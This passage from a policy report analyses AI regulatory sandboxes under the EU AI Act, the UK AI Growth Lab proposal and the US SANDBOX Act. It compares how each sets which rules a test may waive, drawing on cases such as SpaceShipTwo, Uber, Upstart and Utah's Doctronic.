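Law enforcement is exempt from the consent rule when asking for consent would make the test impossible, an exception the European Commission's *Recital 141* also mentions. Police testing software that looks for signs of fraud in bank records, for example, could not realistically ask the suspects first. In return, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on these people, and the police must delete these people's data afterwards. An alert from the software could not lead to an arrest, so in practice the police can only run it silently, as the AI Airlock's participants did. Police register such tests in a non-public part of the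 database, so the people whose records the software searched may never find out, and have to trust officials to check that it did them no harm.

Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the authority and the company agree on the safeguards for a real-world test inside a sandbox. The sandbox plan must now include any real-world testing plan. It is still unclear whether every condition in Article 60, such as consent, also applies inside the sandbox. If some do not, people could have firmer protection in tests outside a sandbox than inside one.

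The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, while keeping the existing rules on testing those products. The new *Article 60a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets countries allow tests of AI in other products, including cars, aircraft and machinery. The authority must agree a plan with the company, so its silence apparently does not count as approval. Most of the Article 60 conditions carry over, but the requirement that the AI's decisions be reversible does not. This omission makes sense for cars, because a failure to brake cannot be undone.

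The consent requirement does carry over, but it covers only test participants, and a pedestrian crossing the road probably does not count as one. Bystanders depend instead on a general requirement that each country's scheme ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 60a may also contain the Act's closest equivalent to a waiver. Tests must comply with existing product law, but that law's requirements do not affect Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". This could let a company bypass a rule that would make its test impossible, though the clause's scope is unclear.

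### Banned practices

Article 5 of the Act bans practices such as social scoring. The bans apply to testing outside a sandbox, and nothing in Article 57 lets officials lift them inside one. They cover using a system as well as selling it, so a company cannot avoid them by calling its project a test. The protection from fines is unlikely to help a company that breaks the bans, because an authority could not properly agree to a plan that involved a banned practice.

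The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI that generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer may not market a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces it. The bans therefore cover carelessness, while the comparable Texas rule applies only to a developer whose sole intent is to produce illegal material.

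The new bans allow some safety testing. Developers can still build systems with the technical ability to generate images. According to the law's preamble, testers may also try to make a system produce child abuse material to check that its safeguards work, where national law provides a defence.

### What is left for a sandbox to relax?

Most of a developer's high-risk duties begin when it puts a system on the market or into service, but a sandbox is for systems that have not got that far. It is therefore not obvious which rules a sandbox could relax. The answer depends on the stage that the warehouse software has reached:

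1. In the laboratory, the Act does not apply. Article 2, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before launch.
2. In a real-world test, that exclusion no longer holds. But the Act defines real-world testing so that a test meeting the conditions of Article 57 or 60 does not count as putting the system on the market. The company can therefore test the software on real applicants before it completes a conformity assessment.
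3. At launch, the high-risk duties apply in full.

The second stage gives companies considerable relief, but the legislature wrote that relief into a definition, and a company can get it without joining a sandbox. The American exemption for device trials is similar in this respect.

The sandbox itself adds advice, access to data under Article 59, an exit report and protection from fines. Since few of the Act's duties apply to a company before launch, the protection from fines mainly covers mistakes in the test and breaches of other laws. Data protection law is probably the most important of these, because it applies as soon as a developer starts training on personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Persuading the data protection authority to take part may therefore be worth more to a company than immunity from fines under the AI Act.

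In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, legal scholar Ahern (2025) interprets the scheme as preparing companies to comply with the rules, with no power to relax them. Early fintech sandboxes helped firms deal with financial rules not designed for their products. The EU's sandboxes instead accompany a new law written for AI, so the main difficulty is working out what that law requires.

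*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a sandbox can produce evidence about a system. Some sandbox projects involve only legal and procedural oversight, while others include structured technical tests. The researchers built open-source software that combines the results of different testing tools into reports for officials, engineers and lawyers.

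On either reading, the EU's scheme barely counts as a regulatory sandbox by the British government's strict definition. France's data protection authority calls its own scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox", because taking part does not remove any legal constraints.

Under Article 57, officials must use their discretion to support innovation, within the limits of the law. For example, an official might accept simpler evidence of human oversight from a company with ten employees, but could not waive the oversight requirement.

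### Later deadlines and few sandboxes

Countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, extended that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the warehouse company will have only four months to use it before the company's duties begin.

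The delay also gives companies a reason to skip the sandbox. A system lawfully on the market before the duties take effect can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The warehouse company might therefore prefer to launch in November 2027. A developer that kept improving its model, as Upstart did, would soon lose this advantage.

The European Commission must also adopt an implementing act setting detailed rules on how the sandboxes operate. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), says the Commission published a draft in December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that the draft would make participation free for small companies and let authorities recover costs from larger ones. The act was apparently still a draft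 in October 2026.

Without common rules, countries have to design their sandboxes separately. Marcelin and Ahern warn that companies might choose the least demanding one. A lenient authority could also affect other countries, because assessors must give weight to its exit reports. The Digital Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, which could set a common standard for at least some products.

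In August 2025, Ahern found only one AI sandbox in operation under the Act, in Spain. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced plans and 16 had not said what they would do. Some authorities have since practised running sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a simulated sandbox and Germany's part in EUSAiR, an EU-funded pilot project. Buscemi and colleagues worked as testers in a EUSAiR pilot that led to an official exit report.

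Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December, the Spanish authority used the experience to write and publish guidelines on complying with the Act, which companies that never entered the sandbox can also use. This is a good result for the public money spent, but it gives other companies less reason to apply.

### A recommendation that accepts exemptions

The recommendation that member states agreed on 4 December 2026 is more permissive than the AI Act. Under it, a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, The Brussels Times reports. But officials cannot use it to waive the AI Act, because a non-binding recommendation cannot override an EU regulation. The Commission also intended it for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU law.

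The recommendation therefore matters mostly for national rules. A country could exempt a delivery robot from its own traffic law, but not from any duties the robot's maker has under the AI Act.

Countries should set conditions on matters such as eligibility, participants' liability and confidentiality. The Brussels Times does not mention any list of protections that must stay in force, so each country will probably have to decide which ones must. According to 1848's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note on the proposal, the Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, so countries will have little official analysis to guide them.

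### Does a sandbox without waivers attract anyone?

Ahern doubts that the AI Act's sandboxes offer companies enough. She points to the lack of relaxed rules, companies' possible worries about confidentiality, and the fact that taking part does not give them a presumption of conformity. Companies that follow an official technical standard get this presumption, which means that authorities assume their systems comply unless there is evidence otherwise. The warehouse company could spend months showing its software to officials and still face the same assessment as a competitor that stayed out.

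There are good reasons to withhold the presumption. The authority would be vouching for a product it had helped to shape, and the company might soon change it. The CFPB ran into trouble when people took its letters to Upstart as an endorsement. The official standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Until the standards arrive, a regulator's advice is more useful.

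The participation figures do not clearly show how much waivers matter in attracting companies. Spain's 12 systems show that some companies will join without a waiver, but not how many were interested. About 40 companies and institutions applied to the pilot of Britain's AI Airlock, which also waives nothing, and only four completed it, so advice alone can attract more applicants than a small scheme can handle. Utah, which does relax rules, had about 40 new proposals to assess in 2026 despite having fewer than four million people. This suggests that waivers strongly attract companies, although the schemes cover different products and count applicants differently.

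How useful a sandbox is largely depends on why a company needs help. Doctronic needed relief because Utah's licensing rules did not allow software to renew prescriptions by itself. The warehouse company can lawfully sell its software once it complies with the AI Act, so it mainly needs to know what compliance involves. An AI sandbox would be less useful for an autonomous scan reader if a country's radiation rules required a human to evaluate each scan, because Article 57 would not let officials suspend those rules.

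The main defence of the EU's approach is that an administrator should not be able to suspend people's rights. The Act's requirements are meant to protect job applicants, patients and others who take no part in the discussions between a company and its regulator. If officials could waive the rules against biased data, for example, they would be removing a protection that belongs to job applicants.

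This argument is persuasive for data protection and discrimination, but weaker for administrative duties. The EU has just postponed the high-risk duties for recruitment software by 16 months and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies, so it does not treat every requirement as fixed. However, the legislature made those changes in public and for every company in the same position, whereas a waiver would favour the company that negotiated it.

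The legislature could also let sandbox authorities relax a short list of administrative duties, such as the format of technical documentation, and keep everything else fixed. Smaller companies can already use a simplified documentation form, so the extra relief would probably be too small to persuade many companies to join.

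## Two proposals for broad waiver powers: Britain's AI Growth Lab and the US SANDBOX Act

Officials running an AI sandbox in the EU can waive almost nothing, but two proposals from autumn 2025 would let officials in Britain and the US waive rules across most of the economy. Britain's AI Growth Lab would not allow waivers on certain subjects, such as workers' rights. The US SANDBOX Act would let officials waive the rules that agencies make under statutes, but not the statutes themselves. Neither scheme has run a test yet, so any judgement has to rest mainly on the texts of the proposals.

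### How the AI Growth Lab would work

Under the proposal DSIT published in October 2025, Parliament would pass an Act allowing ministers to create sandboxes, each for a particular innovation, such as AI for planning assessments or autonomous robots in factories. Ministers would set up each sandbox through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely than an Act. The secondary legislation would modify named sector rules for a limited time. Each firm would then receive a licence with its own safeguards, monitoring and restrictions.

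The Act would also set "red lines", rules that no sandbox could modify. The Lab could end a pilot at any time, and consumers would keep their rights to compensation under consumer law, contract and tort.

DSIT has not decided who would run the Lab. A central government body might be better at spotting uses of AI that cross several sectors, while a lead regulator would know its own sector better. But a central body would be promoting AI while deciding when a pilot had become too dangerous. Regulators might have a milder version of this conflict, since the government plans to strengthen their duty to consider economic growth.

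### Two lists of red lines

The proposal gives two different lists of intended red lines, one in its main text and one in question 15, which asks the public what else to protect. The table compares both with the safeguards named in the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), which describe the bill that would create the powers.

| Protection | Main text, October 2025 | Question 15, October 2025 | Briefing notes, May 2026 |
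|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fundamental or human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workers' protections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Safety provisions | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Redress | Unaffected, but not on the list | Yes | Not named |

Leaving safety out of question 15 may have been careless drafting, because the question only gives examples. But when Earl Russell asked in the House of Lords in March 2026 whether safety obligations would be among the red lines, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not confirm that they would. She promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

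A safeguard in this sense lets ministers suspend a safety rule if they put something else in place, so it is weaker than a red line, which would stop them from suspending the rule. The FAA, for example, had seven compensating measures for SpaceShipTwo when it waived part of the hazard analysis. The briefing notes also promise "strict safeguards" instead of red lines. In a July 2026 pamphlet for businesses, the UK government promises legal safeguards and a power to pause or stop tests, but names no protected subjects.

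### The radiology pilot crosses a red line

One of DSIT's examples shows why a red line around safety is hard to write. The radiation rules that require a human to read each scan exist to protect patients. DSIT suggests modifying them to pilot autonomous AI, because some models will probably match or surpass human accuracy. A red line covering every safety provision would make this pilot illegal. To allow the pilot, the red line must cover only some safety provisions, and DSIT does not say which.

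The case for trying the pilot is strong. According to the UK Government's briefing notes, nearly 750,000 imaging cases in the past year waited more than four weeks to be reported, 31% more than the year before. Demand for imaging is growing by about 7% a year and the radiology workforce by about 3.9%. If both trends continued for five years, each radiologist would have about 16% more scans to report. Every four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%, according to the notes.

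The evidence that AI could safely take over from radiologists is thinner. The notes cite research in which AI did better than 78–90% of radiologists on "certain prediction tasks". But a radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to notice anything that might be wrong, including things nobody asked about, so a good score on one task doesn't show that AI can do the whole job safely. This uncertainty is a reason to test the system, and also to be careful about which protections the test removes.

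Other examples have the same problem. DSIT notes that independent financial advisers cannot lawfully recommend an investment if they cannot explain the recommendation, which limits their use of opaque AI models. It presents this rule as a barrier to innovation, but customers might well call it a consumer protection, and consumer protections are on both lists. Delivery robots face laws about what may use the pavement, some dating from 1835, but keeping vehicles off the pavement also protects pedestrians.

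Such conflicts will be common, because rules that stop AI from doing a job often work by requiring a person to do it, and legislators often imposed that requirement to protect someone.

Parliament could resolve the conflict by fixing an outcome, for example that no pilot may make patients less safe. But officials would have to predict before each pilot whether it would meet that standard, and the FAA's mistake with SpaceShipTwo shows that such predictions can be badly wrong. Parliament could instead fix individual provisions. For example, it could keep the rule that a professional must justify each exposure to radiation, require a named person to answer for the results, and leave open who or what reads the scan. This would be clearer but much more work, because the Lab is meant to cover the whole economy.

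Neither list mentions the environment, although DSIT suggests using AI to help with environmental impact assessments. A human would still make the planning decision in that example, which makes the gap less worrying.

### What respondents wanted

DSIT's call for evidence closed in January 2026. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) welcomed the plan to make employment law a red line, but suggested that the Lab could review some employment rules under suitable conditions. In IFOW's case studies, rules on redundancy and consultation seemed to discourage employers from redesigning jobs early, when there is still time to improve them. Employment law is probably too broad a category for a red line if even a supporter wants exceptions.

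IFOW also proposed using sandboxes to test possible laws in areas that have none. This would have suited Arizona in 2018, where the problem was a lack of rules for self-driving cars. A sandbox there could have tested a requirement to monitor operators' attention, for example.

Others questioned whether rules are the main obstacle. DSIT reports that 60% of businesses responding to an earlier call for evidence said regulation was a barrier to adopting AI, but businesses with complaints are more likely to respond. DSIT also relies on the doubtful financial-sandbox figures about investment and speed to market. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* accepts that the Lab would make AI easier to adopt, but argues that the most significant barriers are a lack of skills, data that are not ready to use, and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do, none of which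 a waiver would fix.

The industry body techUK, in *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment*, welcomed the Lab as a step towards regulation that helps companies deploy AI safely. Eleonor Duhs, a lawyer who led Britain's negotiations on the EU's data protection law, urged particular caution about which rules the government removes or stops enforcing, according to IAPP's *The potential and perils of the UK's AI Growth Labs proposal*.

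The consumer group Which? (2025), the research network Responsible AI UK (2026) and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (Webster, 2026) also responded to the AI Growth Lab proposal. DSIT promised to publish a summary of all the responses. When an MP asked in May 2026 about a government response, the minister gave no date, according to Parallel Parliament. Readers may therefore have to find each submission to learn which red lines the public asked for.

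### A plan for AI becomes a plan for everything

By May 2026 the Lab had become part of a plan to create sandbox powers for the whole economy through the Regulating for Growth Bill. The UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) lists the Lab as one use of those powers, alongside autonomous ships, medicines and pavement robots. John Healey, the new Chancellor, kept the plan in September. In October the government began scoping a separate sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

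The wider scope makes red lines harder to write, because a single list now has to work for cancer drugs, cargo ships and chatbots. It is unclear whether the Bill will contain such a list. The public may also have less say in each sandbox. In a September announcement, Healey told ministers that public consultations are not always required and encouraged departments to seek people's views in other ways, according to HM Treasury.

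The Bill would also let the government quickly make successful changes permanent. DSIT suggested doing this through secondary legislation, with "appropriate parliamentary scrutiny". This resembles a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament without a new Act. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* supports the idea and expresses hope that it will be "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", because a quick route to reform would help update an outdated rulebook.

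Speed helps because a firm with a successful product might otherwise have to withdraw it at the end of the pilot and wait years for Parliament to change the law. But a pilot tests the modified rule together with the safeguards in the firm's licence. Suppose autonomous scan reading works well at one hospital, where a radiologist rereads one scan in twenty. The result does not show that it would be safe at every hospital without the rereading. A permanent change should therefore include the licence safeguards, unless a later stage of the pilot has shown that patients do not need them.

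### What the SANDBOX Act would let officials waive

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, S. 2750, in September 2025. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI policy documents, shows that Congress had not enacted it by February 2026. Under the bill, a company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules, and the director would pass the application to each agency responsible for those rules.

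| May be waived | May not be waived |
|---|---|
| Agency rules, including those that a statute expressly requires an agency to adopt | Statutes themselves |
| Guidance, bulletins and published answers to common questions | Consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages or for a remedy such as a court order |

A company that keeps to its agreement would be safe from both civil and criminal enforcement of the waived rules.

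If only statutes are protected from waiver, officials may still be able to remove most of a safeguard, because Congress often writes a general duty into a statute and leaves the details to an agency. The requirement to analyse human error that the FAA waived for SpaceShipTwo is in agency regulations, as is the ten-working-day deadline for telling the FDA about unexpected harm in a device trial. Under the bill, officials could waive either one if a test involved AI.

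A waiver might even get around a limit set by statute. Congress capped exemptions from federal vehicle safety standards at 2,500 vehicles a year, but the standards themselves are agency rules. If officials waived a standard under the SANDBOX Act, the carmaker could argue that it no longer needed an exemption, so the cap did not apply. A court might reject this argument, but the bill does not clearly rule it out.

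The SANDBOX Act would leave some important safeguards in place. The ban on discrimination in lending is in a statute, so a waiver could cover the CFPB's rules but not the ban itself. The bill offers companies less relief here than Upstart's no-action letter did.

The right to sue may be less secure than it looks, because the bill does not specify how courts should treat a claim that depends on the breach of a waived rule.

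### How agencies would weigh the risks

The FAA may grant a waiver only if it will not jeopardise public safety. Agencies under the SANDBOX Act would instead ask whether a plan's benefits outweigh its risks. The benefits can include new jobs, more AI innovation or greater efficiency in the applicant's business. An agency could therefore approve a plan that endangered some people if it expected enough economic gain.

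Agencies would have to consider three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", which might not cover losses from bad pension advice given by software. Discrimination and loss of privacy are not on the list, though some cases would count as unfair or deceptive practices.

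### When an agency does not answer

An agency would have 90 days to decide and could ask for one 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the director would presume that it did not object and could proceed with the application. This is slightly weaker than deemed approval, because the waiver takes effect only after the company signs a written agreement with the director and the head of the agency. An agency that missed the deadline might still be able to block a waiver by refusing to sign, and the bill does not specify what happens in that case.

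The argument for a deadline is that delay also harms people. Officials take the blame if a product they approved injures someone, but few people notice when a useful product never arrives. A regulator can also effectively reject an idea by not answering, because a start-up with six months of money left cannot wait two years for a decision.

But the bill lets an application through if the agency does nothing, which is the easiest course for an overworked agency. To refuse an application, the agency must explain how the waiver could cause harm, estimate how likely the harm is, and show why changes to the plan would not solve the problem. This is hardest to do for an unfamiliar product.

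The agency's silence would also weaken later safeguards. The written agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks the agency described in its decision, and the company must tell consumers about those risks. Without a written decision, the company might have nothing specific to reduce or disclose. Outsiders might also struggle to challenge the waiver in court, since the agency's written decision is one of the steps the bill allows courts to review.

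The 30-day rules for American device trials and the EU's real-world tests are less dangerous than default approval under the SANDBOX Act, because those tests are subject to other protections even if no official has read the plan. Most of the Act's product-specific safeguards would come from a review that a company could skip if officials did not respond in time.

Congress could keep the deadline and remove much of the danger by treating an agency's silence as a refusal. The company could then appeal to the director, who would have to examine the risks and give reasons. The bill already allows this appeal when an agency turns a company down.

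### The director's other powers

On appeal, the director has 60 days to decide whether the company has addressed the agency's concerns, and can approve the waiver if it has. The White House could therefore overrule the FDA about a medical device or the FAA about a rocket. An appeal is a reasonable check on an agency that rejects everything, but the director would also be responsible for a programme meant to promote AI. The bill's stated purposes are developing AI, expanding economic opportunity, creating jobs and supporting innovation, and do not include finding out which rules people need.

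The director could also apply for waivers without a company's request. If an agency refused one, the director would prepare a statement in reply and then decide whether it was good enough. Once such a waiver was in place, any company could apply to use it after signing an agreement.

A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for two years each time, up to a total of ten years. A sandbox agreement in Utah can last three years at most. The director would have to renew a waiver unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach. The bill allows testing "on a limited basis" but sets no maximum number of users. A waiver could therefore be closer to a private set of regulations than to a test, because a company could serve millions of people for a decade under relaxed rules.

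### Fast reports, slow brakes

Companies would have 72 hours to report any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. This deadline is much shorter than the FDA or the EU generally sets, though longer than those in Utah's newer medical pilots. The 72 hours start when the incident happens, so a company could miss the deadline before it knew anything was wrong.

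Officials could do little with the report. The bill lets the director revoke a waiver only if the company breaks its agreement, and even then the company gets at least 30 days to correct the problem. If an AI system gave several patients dangerous advice while its developer followed every agreed term and reported each injury on time, the director would have no clear power to end the waiver before the two years were up. DSIT's proposal is much safer on this point because the Lab could end a pilot at any time.

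An agency would have other options. It could insist on an emergency stop clause before signing the agreement, or use any powers that a statute gives it directly, such as NHTSA's power to order a recall of defective cars. But an agreement signed in a hurry might not include a stop clause, and not every agency has strong emergency powers.

### The best case for each side

Supporters of the SANDBOX Act can point out that the rules would still apply to everyone who had not obtained a waiver. A company whose product is regulated by four agencies could submit one application, and each agency would decide only about its own rules. Agencies would have to justify refusals, which might expose requirements that nobody can defend. If an agency explained what was wrong with a company's plan, the company could fix it and get a second decision within 60 days.

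The bill would also make its sandbox more transparent than most that have already run. The director would tell Congress every year which rules had been waived, how many consumers this affected and what harm had resulted. Permanent changes would need a fast-tracked vote in both houses. However, the director could recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", even if no company had tested operating without it.

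The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's definitions give this charge some support, because the programme covers any product, business model or production method that uses AI "in whole or in part". A chemical plant that used AI to schedule its shifts could apply for relief from a pollution rule, since the bill does not require the rule to have anything to do with AI. The plant would have to explain why it needed the waiver, and the agency could refuse.

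The critics are right that the SANDBOX Act's waiver power is too broad. Congress could easily fix part of this by limiting waivers to rules that obstruct the AI itself, as the British radiation rules obstruct autonomous scan reading. The objection to giving the White House the final say over safety agencies would be harder to meet, because the sponsors want a way around agencies they consider too cautious.

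A narrower American proposal covers only finance. Section 10509 of the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about digital assets, would create AI Innovation Labs at financial regulators. This would at least involve officials who know the rules. The clause's status since September 2026 is unclear.

### Drawing the line by subject or by rank

Britain's plan sorts rules by what they protect, and the SANDBOX Act by who made them. The table applies both methods to the same rules, the last of which is hypothetical.

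| Rule | By subject | By legal rank |
|---|---|---|
| A statute bans racial discrimination in lending | Fixed, as a fundamental right | Fixed |
| An agency rule requires rocket companies to analyse human error | Fixed, if safety is a red line | Waivable |
| An agency rule sets a deadline for reporting injuries in device trials | Probably fixed, if safety is a red line | Waivable |
| A statute requires companies to file a form on paper | Flexible | Fixed |

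Sorting rules by legal rank is clear, because a company, a judge or a patient can usually look up whether a rule is in a statute. But a rule's rank often reflects how busy or trusting the legislature was when it passed the law, so officials may be able to waive a vital duty but not a trivial one. Britain's requirement for a human reader is in its radiation regulations rather than an Act, so under the American method officials could waive it without any argument about safety.

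Sorting rules by subject protects things people care about, but someone has to decide which rules count as safety provisions or consumer protections. If ministers decide, one who wants to waive a rule can define the category to exclude it. If courts decide, a company may not know whether its pilot is legal until halfway through. Britain's red lines would need to be especially precise, because the planned powers would let the government suspend "legislation", which could include Acts of Parliament.

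A rule's legal rank works better as the limit on waivers when legislators know that officials will use it that way. Texas was more direct and named the exact provisions that officials may not waive. This made its limit as clear as the SANDBOX Act's and let the state choose what to protect.

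## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases use several methods, including limits by subject and by legal rank, to separate rules that a test may relax from rules that must hold.

| Case | Who drew the line | What they relaxed | What stayed fixed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sandboxes | Regulators in Singapore and Britain, within their statutory powers | Mostly requirements about a firm's size, wealth and experience in Singapore; the regulator's own rules in Britain | Four requirements that Singapore intended to maintain; Britain's statutory minimum for every authorised firm | Hardly anyone measured what happened to customers |
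| Upstart | The CFPB, in letters to one company | Its own enforcement of fair-lending law | State enforcement and private lawsuits | The model changed faster than the CFPB could review it |
| SpaceShipTwo | The FAA, applying a general safety test | The analysis of human and software error | Other permit rules, meant to protect the public | The copilot made one mistake, which destroyed the vehicle and killed him |
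| Self-driving cars | State officials; Congress and NHTSA for vehicle standards | Equipment standards for a few unusual vehicles. Arizona waived nothing but required little | Traffic law, most vehicle standards and, in California, permits | An Uber car killed a pedestrian. Cruise left the dragging of another out of its reports |
| Clinical trials | Congress and the FDA | Approval before sale, most manufacturing rules and, in narrow cases, consent | Ethics review, monitoring and reports of harm | Researchers allegedly ignored several safeguards, and a patient died |
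| Utah and Texas | Utah's AI office, by contract; the Texas legislature | Professional licensing and other authorisations | The contract's terms in Utah; named bans and disclosure duties in Texas | Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for malpractice. Texas has no known results |
| EU AI Act | The EU's legislature | Fines, and some limits on reusing personal data | Bans, liability for damage and almost everything else | Few countries opened a sandbox, and the EU postponed the deadline |
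| AI Growth Lab and SANDBOX Act | Parliament and ministers; Congress and the White House | Named sector rules in Britain; federal agency rules in the US | Red lines, still undecided, in Britain; statutes and the right to sue in the US | Neither has run a test |

### How the tests failed

Three of the eight cases include a death, but only one of the deaths followed a decision to waive a safety rule. The cases are useful for showing how the failures differ, but eight are too few to show how common each kind is, and fatal accidents are over-represented because they lead to long investigations.

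SpaceShipTwo is the only case in which officials waived a rule that might have revealed the danger. Investigators documented the waiver thoroughly, although nobody can know whether a full hazard analysis would have saved the copilot. The 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which is not among the eight cases, gives this pattern some support. Before the explosion, federal officials routinely granted exemptions to deepwater operators, mostly from rules on testing blowout preventers, which seal a well in an emergency. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of waivers and exemptions in American law, concludes that such exemptions appear to have contributed to the disaster. Like a hazard analysis, a test of a blowout preventer can reveal a problem in time to fix it.

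Arizona lacked a needed rule before the Tempe crash, and accident investigators blamed the crash partly on the state's weak oversight. The evidence that a permit would have prevented the crash is weaker, because California's permits had not stopped Uber from testing the same system. Utah also lacked a needed rule, though the gap was less serious, because its first contract with Doctronic did not prohibit liability disclaimers.

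The pattern with the broadest support is failure to follow or check mandatory rules. Cruise accepted responsibility for submitting a false record, and the FDA alleged that the gene therapy researchers had broken several rules meant to protect patients like Jesse Gelsinger. The pattern is more credible because it appears in fields with little in common. But these failures are also the easiest to find, because they can lead to fines or settlements, whereas a missing rule may leave no record.

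Upstart and Payactiv both gave up their relief so they could change their products without waiting for the CFPB. The companies and the regulator broadly agreed on this reason, so there is little doubt that the relief could not keep up with changes to the products. There is no comparable evidence that customers were worse off as a result.

The lack of data on outcomes is well documented for financial sandboxes. Allen (2025), a law professor and longtime critic of sandboxes, reviewed ten years of evidence in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* and found the same gap. The other kinds of failure could therefore have occurred unnoticed, though the gap does not prove that customers suffered.

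Allen describes research by Douglas Sarro on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from traditional securities, or after it had harmed enough consumers to draw public attention.

### Five ways to draw the line

Each way of drawing the line came under pressure, either from deadlines or from officials' wish to promote an industry.

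Singapore expanded its list of what may be relaxed when respondents to a consultation asked for more. The American rules for clinical trials are harder to change. The FDA spent seven years writing its consent exception for minimal-risk trials, and researchers had to rely on an informal promise in the meantime. A list that is slow to change can therefore push officials to grant relief informally.

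Texas lists what may not be waived, but there is no sign yet that any company has challenged the list. Britain's planned red lines have already changed as its plan for AI expanded into a bill to promote growth across the economy.

Limits set in higher-ranking law were the hardest for officials to waive. The FCA could not excuse a start-up insurer from the statutory minimum, however promising its product, and officials in the EU cannot waive the AI Act. But companies can still press the legislature to change the law, and the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These limits also depend on how a legislature happened to divide powers. Knight and Mitchell point out in *The Sandbox Paradox* that the FCA could offer limited licences because it licenses firms, while the CFPB has no such licensing role and so could not offer them.

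The general safety test failed most clearly when the FAA, under review deadlines and citing the benefits of space tourism, waived part of SpaceShipTwo's hazard analysis. However, one bad decision does not discredit every such test. The FAA also waives some drone rules, and Coglianese and colleagues report that it has done so when an operator proposed an alternative the agency found just as safe. This makes the applicant responsible for proposing a safe alternative.

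Contracts were the most adaptable. Utah wrote stricter terms for later companies after finding gaps in Doctronic's agreement. But a contract lasts only as long as both sides want it, and Upstart left when its agreement became inconvenient.

A deadline is less dangerous if the safeguards apply whether or not an official responds. From December 2016 to September 2020, Australia let financial technology firms test certain products without a licence if they notified the regulator and met published conditions. According to Knight and Mitchell, these included limits on customers and transactions, disclosures, and enough resources to compensate customers. Under the scheme that replaced it, the regulator has 30 days to block a firm. If the regulator doesn't respond, the firm can start testing, but the regulator can later remove a firm that fails to meet the criteria. The SANDBOX Act would be riskier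 because most of its safeguards depend on the agency's review.

A duty to promote innovation can weaken any of these methods by making officials less willing to use their powers. Allen warns that regulators may become "cheerleaders" for the firms they select. Sarro found that Canadian regulators had the authority to stop the cryptocurrency platforms from operating, but that using it might have interfered with their efforts to appear friendly to innovation. Ontario's regulator also had a legal mandate to facilitate innovation.

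### Lists or discretion?

Scholars disagree about whether a legislature should list what a sandbox may relax or let officials decide. The dispute is older than sandboxes, because exemptions and waivers are common throughout regulation. Coglianese and colleagues conservatively estimate that American federal law contains about one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one.

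The main argument for lists is that discretion invites lobbying. A company that wants a waiver has a strong incentive to lobby for it, while the people the waiver might harm each have less at stake and may never hear of the application. American law does little to correct this imbalance. Coglianese and colleagues found that agencies face weaker requirements for transparency and judicial review when they lift obligations than when they impose them.

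Knight and Mitchell argue that a place in a sandbox is worth more to a company if its competitors do not have one, so companies already inside have a reason to lobby against admitting others. They draw on the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One remedy they discuss is to admit any firm that meets objective criteria, as Australia originally did. They acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether companies have captured sandboxes in this way.

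Capture can also happen without lobbying. The advocacy group Public Citizen argues that when a product lies outside a regulator's expertise, the regulator ends up learning about it from the company. In its criticism of the SANDBOX Act, the Center for Progressive Reform argues that using deregulation to hand out political favours is prone to abuse. LPE Project's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* places the bill in a wider pattern of presidents using individual exemptions to control the administration.

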